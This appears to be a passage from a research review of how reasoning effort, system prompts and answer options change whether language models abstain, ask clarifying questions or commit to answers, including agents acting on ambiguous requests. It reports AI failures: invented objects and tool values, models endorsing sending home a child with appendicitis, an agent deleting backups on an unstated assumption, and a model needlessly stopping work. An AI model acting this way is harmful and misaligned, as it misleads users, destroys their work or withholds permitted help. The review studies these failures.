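The model abstained on 267 fewer instructions at high effort than with no reasoning, and the first two rows account for 260 of them. On the other problems, a little reasoning made the model more likely to abstain when it lacked a required ability, such as a sense of smell, but more reasoning reversed the gain.

Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model construct a plausible plan, and their analysis of the larger GPT-5.4's failures fits this. The model most often failed by picking one possible target without asking. Other failures included inventing an object and proposing to squeeze something to sense a property the robot couldn't measure.

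Suppose each idea that a model considers has a 10% chance of looking like a workable plan. If the model considers ten independent ideas, the chance that at least one looks workable rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Considering more ideas is useful when a good plan exists and the model can recognise it. When no good plan exists, considering more ideas makes the model more likely to find a bad plan that looks workable.

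The benchmark contains only flawed instructions, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 Mini became worse at telling flawed instructions from sound ones or just more willing to act. The effort setting mattered much less than the prompt. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, telling GPT-5.4 Mini it was allowed to abstain raised its abstention rate from 15% to 88%.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested the same model on requests to fix bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. The increase is well within the margin of error of about 7 points, but there was no sign of the decline seen with the robot instructions.

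### Whether answerable questions explain the split

More reasoning may help when a question has an answer and hurt when it doesn't, which would explain these mixed results. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The gains in accuracy and calibration all come from answerable questions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate fell on instructions that it should not have followed. In AbstentionBench, a larger reasoning budget also raised accuracy without improving abstention.

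But there are exceptions on both sides. Longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 worse at the question about the apple and the orange, even though the answer is obvious. More effort did no measurable harm on the requests to fix imaginary bugs, which had no valid fix, and low effort even helped GPT-5.4 Mini recognise what a robot couldn't do.

It may matter more whether the model can check its ideas against something. A coding agent can inspect the program and find that it already works. A model answering a trivia question can compare its first answer with other names it remembers. But thinking longer won't reveal which object a user meant by "that", and irrelevant numbers in a counting question give a model more to work on without helping it count. This explanation fits most of the results, but no one has tested it directly.

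The studies also measure different things. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level, Jurayj and colleagues applied an external threshold, and Yeke and colleagues recorded what the model did. A model could report lower confidence after longer reasoning and still carry out a faulty instruction. A better test would give one model matched answerable and unanswerable questions at every effort setting and record both its stated confidence and its reply.

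### Recent models that choose their own length

Results for more recent models are sparse, and most show small effects. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' claims against a reference model of a simulated world. GPT-5.5 made false claims 4.8% of the time with no reasoning and 4.8–5.0% at the other reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% with no reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting. Most of Sonnet's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its error rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. On questions that tested how the models handled uncertainty, both had error rates of about 1% or less at every setting, which left little room for improvement.

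By contrast, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested models on choosing the best explanation for a set of events and found that higher effort made them more accurate on the hardest third of the problems. This matches the results on answerable questions, but the test did not let the models abstain.

Some current models decide whether to reason before replying. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) varied the effort setting of one such model, Claude Opus 5, on questions with two options. The setting changed how often the model reasoned at all, but had no detectable effect on which option it chose. Since the model had to pick one, the result doesn't show whether more effort would have made it hedge or abstain.

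Letting a model choose how long to reason makes the effect of reasoning harder to measure. Suppose that reasoning lowers a model's abstention rate by 10 percentage points, and that a higher effort setting raises the share of replies with reasoning from 40% to 60%. The overall abstention rate would then fall by only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which a small study could easily miss. Comparing replies with and without reasoning would not solve the problem, because the model probably reasons more often about harder questions. Researchers would need to run the same questions both with reasoning turned on and with it turned off, if the developer allows it.

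## How system prompts shift the point of commitment

As the robot experiment showed, a sentence in the prompt can change a model's willingness to answer far more than its effort setting does. An instruction can change how sure the model has to be before it answers, what kinds of reply it may give, and how long the reply can be. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't add knowledge or make the model's confidence more reliable. At best, it leads the model to use more of the information it already has.

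Suppose someone asks an AI agent to "delete the old backups" from a server that holds 30 of them, without explaining what counts as old. Three system prompts could lead to these replies:

- "Be concise": "Done. I deleted 22 backups."
- "Ask if anything is missing": "Should I delete everything from before this year, or keep only the latest five?"
- "Finish without asking": "I deleted the 22 backups from before this year. I assumed that was what you meant by old."

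The model may be equally unsure what "old" means in all three cases. It never mentions its assumption when instructed to be concise, and mentions it only after the files are gone when instructed to finish the task. The user has a chance to correct the assumption in time only when the model asks about it first.

Experiments on system prompt instructions score the model's reply. They show how often the model presents an answer as settled, but not whether the instruction changes the point in its reasoning at which it commits to that answer.

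### Medical questions with no right option

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before having enough information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tests five models for the same fault. It uses 500 questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on questions from African medical schools. The correct option was removed from half the questions in each set. The models could always abstain, and a safety version of the prompt required them to unless "highly confident that one of the options is clearly correct".

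The researchers also used 861 health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, and 191 adversarial requests that doctors wrote to elicit unsafe advice. For these, the safety prompt told models to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency, and to express uncertainty if they lacked the information to give specific advice. The table shows how often each model committed when it should not have, before and after the researchers added the safety prompt.

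| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| Health conversations | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
| Adversarial requests | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

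On both exams, the average rate of choosing an invalid option fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models chose an invalid option about 18 percentage points less often and lost only about one point of accuracy on the intact questions. This is a good trade, but it doesn't mean the instruction improved their judgement. Their confidence threshold for answering had been too low, and if a model is usually less confident when the right option is missing, raising the threshold will mostly prevent bad answers.

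The gains in conversation were smaller. Before the safety instruction was added, models answered prematurely most often on questions that lacked context but showed no sign of danger (73–96% of the time, compared with 5–36% on potentially urgent ones). They showed no sign of excessive caution under either prompt, asking for clarification or referring the patient elsewhere on only 3.5% of questions that had enough context.

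The prompts' wording may explain some of the remaining failures. Both prompts asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". The safety version also asked the model to express uncertainty, but on the low-risk questions a model was marked for premature closure unless it sought clarification. An instruction to ask for missing facts might have worked better.

A general rule can also fail when the user asks for something that conflicts with it. One adversarial request described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan under both prompts. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the partial gain resembles the one on AbstentionBench, where a system prompt also reduced the problem without removing it.

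### A threshold stated in the prompt

"Highly confident" is vague, so a developer might state the threshold as a number instead. In the small open models that Moon tested, the number had little effect, but adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised average abstention from 4% to 54%, even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Without that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

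Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model:

1. Make the model answer every question.
2. Ask it, in a new conversation, whether its answer is correct, and read off the probability it gives to "yes".
3. Adjust that probability using questions with known answers, so that it matches how often the model is right.
4. Withhold the answer if the result is below the threshold.

At a threshold of 50%, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, this outside rule answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% and got 82% of those right. The outside rule scored about 18 points per hundred questions, compared with about 5 with the line. The models therefore had enough information to gain points by answering many more questions, but the line made them abstain too often.

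The advantage was smaller at higher thresholds, and at 75% it could have been due to chance. The outside rule also depends on which questions are used for calibration. When Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of trivia and applied the same adjustment to a harder set about obscure facts, the rule did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 75%.

### Rewards announced in the prompt

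In the *I-CALM* prompt, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a confidence score, tell it how many points each outcome earns, and give it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. The points appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

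Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer was right or wrong. The table gives GPT-5 mini's results on questions about obscure facts.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
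| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The simple instruction prevented more errors, but it also prevented more than half of the right answers. It was useless with Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2% of the questions, compared with 45% under I-CALM.

To test whether the I-CALM prompt improved the choice of which questions to answer, Zong and colleagues compared it with a rule that ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the same number as I-CALM, starting from the most confident. They scored each method by the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. I-CALM scored 0.44 to the rule's 0.48 on GPT-5 mini, 0.38 to 0.33 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.49 to 0.28 on Llama. The average improvement they report, 28.7%, is the mean of −8%, +16% and +78%, so most of it comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

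All three parts of the prompt helped GPT-5 mini. Its score fell from 0.44 to 0.38 without the principles, to 0.33 without the points and to 0.30 without the request for confidence. Without that request, it also answered only 25% of the questions. Having to give a number for its confidence seems to stop a model from declining to answer over every small doubt.

GPT-5 mini responded to the emphasis on abstaining, but it did not use the point values to calculate when to answer. In what appears to be the version without the principles, it withheld 48% of its wrong answers. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have moved its confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%, but it still withheld only 47%. When the reward for abstaining was raised from 0.4 points to 40, it withheld 78%. It still gave 68% of its right answers, although an answer could earn at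 most one point and every abstention earned 40.

### When a listed option produces the abstention

The answer options in a question can also make models abstain more. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three recent models logic problems in which a statement was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

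When the researchers repeated the questions the models had abstained on, this time without the option to abstain, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer but declined to, although guessing alone would get 50%. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew the answers to only about a third of the questions, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. Whether abstaining was a mistake depends on the stakes. At 66% accuracy, answering is better than abstaining if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does three times as much.

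The effect may also have a simpler explanation. In these logic datasets, "Unknown" is normally a proper answer, meaning that the facts neither prove nor disprove the statement. The researchers kept only the true and false cases for this test. A model that fails to find a proof may wrongly conclude that none exists, an answer it can't give when "true" and "false" are the only choices. This would explain why the models, when asked why they had abstained, almost always attributed this to the question, and why the extra option hardly mattered on ordinary four-option questions. On intact MedQA questions, for example, models chose it at most 2.5% of the time.

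### Changing the threshold or the judgement

These experiments all show that an instruction can easily make a model abstain more or less often. The numerical threshold in the instruction matters much less than whether abstaining is an obvious choice, so an operator who sees a higher abstention rate and concludes that the model is following the threshold will often be wrong.

It is less clear whether instructions help the model choose which questions to answer. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models on cases where missing evidence may or may not justify the answer "no". For example, a name missing from a guest list shows that the person wasn't invited only if the list is complete. Instructions to abstain reduced the unjustified "no" answers but made the models miss more of the justified ones. Explicit rules for the task raised accuracy in all three models.

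A good rule probably helps because it replaces a vague judgement with a specific one. "Abstain if you are unsure" depends on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the question is faulty. "Ask for the animal's weight before giving a dose" only requires the model to check whether the user has given the weight. An operator can write such a rule when they know in advance which facts matter, as in a veterinary app. Open-ended factual questions have no such checklist, so the threshold for answering has to come from tested confidence scores.

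### Brevity and false premises

A system prompt that asks for short replies can make a model less likely to express doubt, even if the prompt doesn't mention doubt. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, tested 17 models on serious-sounding questions taken from satirical articles. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. In a good reply, the model rejects the premise or admits that it doesn't know of any such plan. Eleven of the models did significantly worse at this, by up to 20%, when the system prompt asked for brief answers than when it was neutral.

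The other six models showed no clear change. Each question seems to have come with only one kind of prompt, so differences between the questions could explain small effects. The models are also old. Because the questions rested on false premises, the result doesn't show that brevity causes errors on ordinary factual questions.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that models fail here because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. Moon's results point to another cause. A request for brevity lowered abstention from 20% to 9% at a threshold of 75%. The effect was much larger in a version of OLMo 3 7B that Moon had trained to follow stated thresholds, where adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions answered from 1% to at least 93%. Lack of space can't explain this, because "I abstain" is only two words.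 The request may instead suggest that the user expects a short answer to the question.

The system prompt line that raised abstention to 91% also required a short reply, but it listed "I abstain" as one of the choices. An operator who wants brief replies should therefore give the model a brief way to decline.

An instruction to be concise can also improve accuracy, as it did for Qwen3-14B at a limit of 512 tokens. How much such an instruction shortens replies depends on the model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request cut reply length by 60% in large models, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but by only 15% in small ones.

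### What developers tell models about asking

Developers' instructions mostly favour making progress before asking questions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for Claude's apps, says that Claude "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification". It also limits Claude to one question per reply and asks for brief caveats. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a similar instruction to answer before asking.

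The Opus 5 prompt is stricter about over-the-counter medicine for children. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude must ask for both, and it must take the dose from the product's label instead of from memory. The rule applies only when the user says the medicine is for a child, so the prednisone question falls under the general instruction. Claude could still follow that instruction by addressing the question without committing to a dose. For example, it could explain that the prescribed amount per kilogram has to be multiplied by the dog's weight, then ask what the dog weighs.

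These prompts cover only part of what users see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Developers who build on the models directly start without this prompt.

OpenAI's advice on when a model should ask for clarification has changed between versions. For developers who wanted more independent agents, the *GPT-5 prompting guide* suggested the instruction "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The agent should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, continue, and record it for the user, since it can always adjust later. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI (2025) offered a prompt to prevent overconfident answers to ambiguous requests, which told the model to ask one to three precise questions or present two or three interpretations. A sample prompt in the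 *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* limits questions to gaps that would "materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI advised developers to specify which ambiguities should lead to a question.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra asks questions more often than earlier models and sometimes stops when the user expects it to continue. The guide therefore offers a prompt to "bias towards action", except when a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. Another prompt tells the model to finish all the authorised work before asking, so that the user has something concrete to approve. This prompt also forbids unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks, so a developer who copies it to reduce questions may also lose useful warnings.

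The guides don't report how much these prompts change behaviour, but they do show that an instruction can become unhelpful when the model changes. A line that corrected one model's reluctance to ask questions could make its successor ask too many. Conflicting instructions in an agent's files can also make GPT-6 Astra stop early. Developers therefore need to retest their prompts when they change models.

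### Needless questions and wrong assumptions

The earlier rule for when to ask a clarifying question also applies to agents, but waiting for a reply or assuming wrongly can waste much more time than in a chat. Suppose an agent is working overnight and a question would hold it up for eight hours. If it is 70% sure which file format the user wants, and the wrong choice would take two hours to fix, guessing loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 hours on average, so it should continue and record the assumption. If it is 95% sure which backups to delete, but a mistake would destroy 400 hours of work, guessing loses 0.05 × 400 = 20 hours on average, so it should ask and wait for a reply.

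"You can always adjust later" is good advice for drafting a document but bad for deleting one, because a recorded assumption helps only if someone reads it while the mistake can still be fixed.

Small assumptions also add up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. Asking about all 20 would make the agent almost useless, so it needs to ask only about the few where a mistake would have serious consequences.

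Unprompted, models can't be relied on to hold back a tool call when required information is missing. In Phare's tests of tool use, Le Jeune and colleagues left out a detail the tool needed. This lowered accuracy more than any other change they made to the requests, because models tended to invent the missing value.

An agent can often avoid choosing between guessing and stopping by doing the reversible work first. It could list the 22 backups it proposes to delete, ask for approval, and work on something else while it waits. The user then spends only a few seconds reading, and a wrong guess about what "old" means does no harm.
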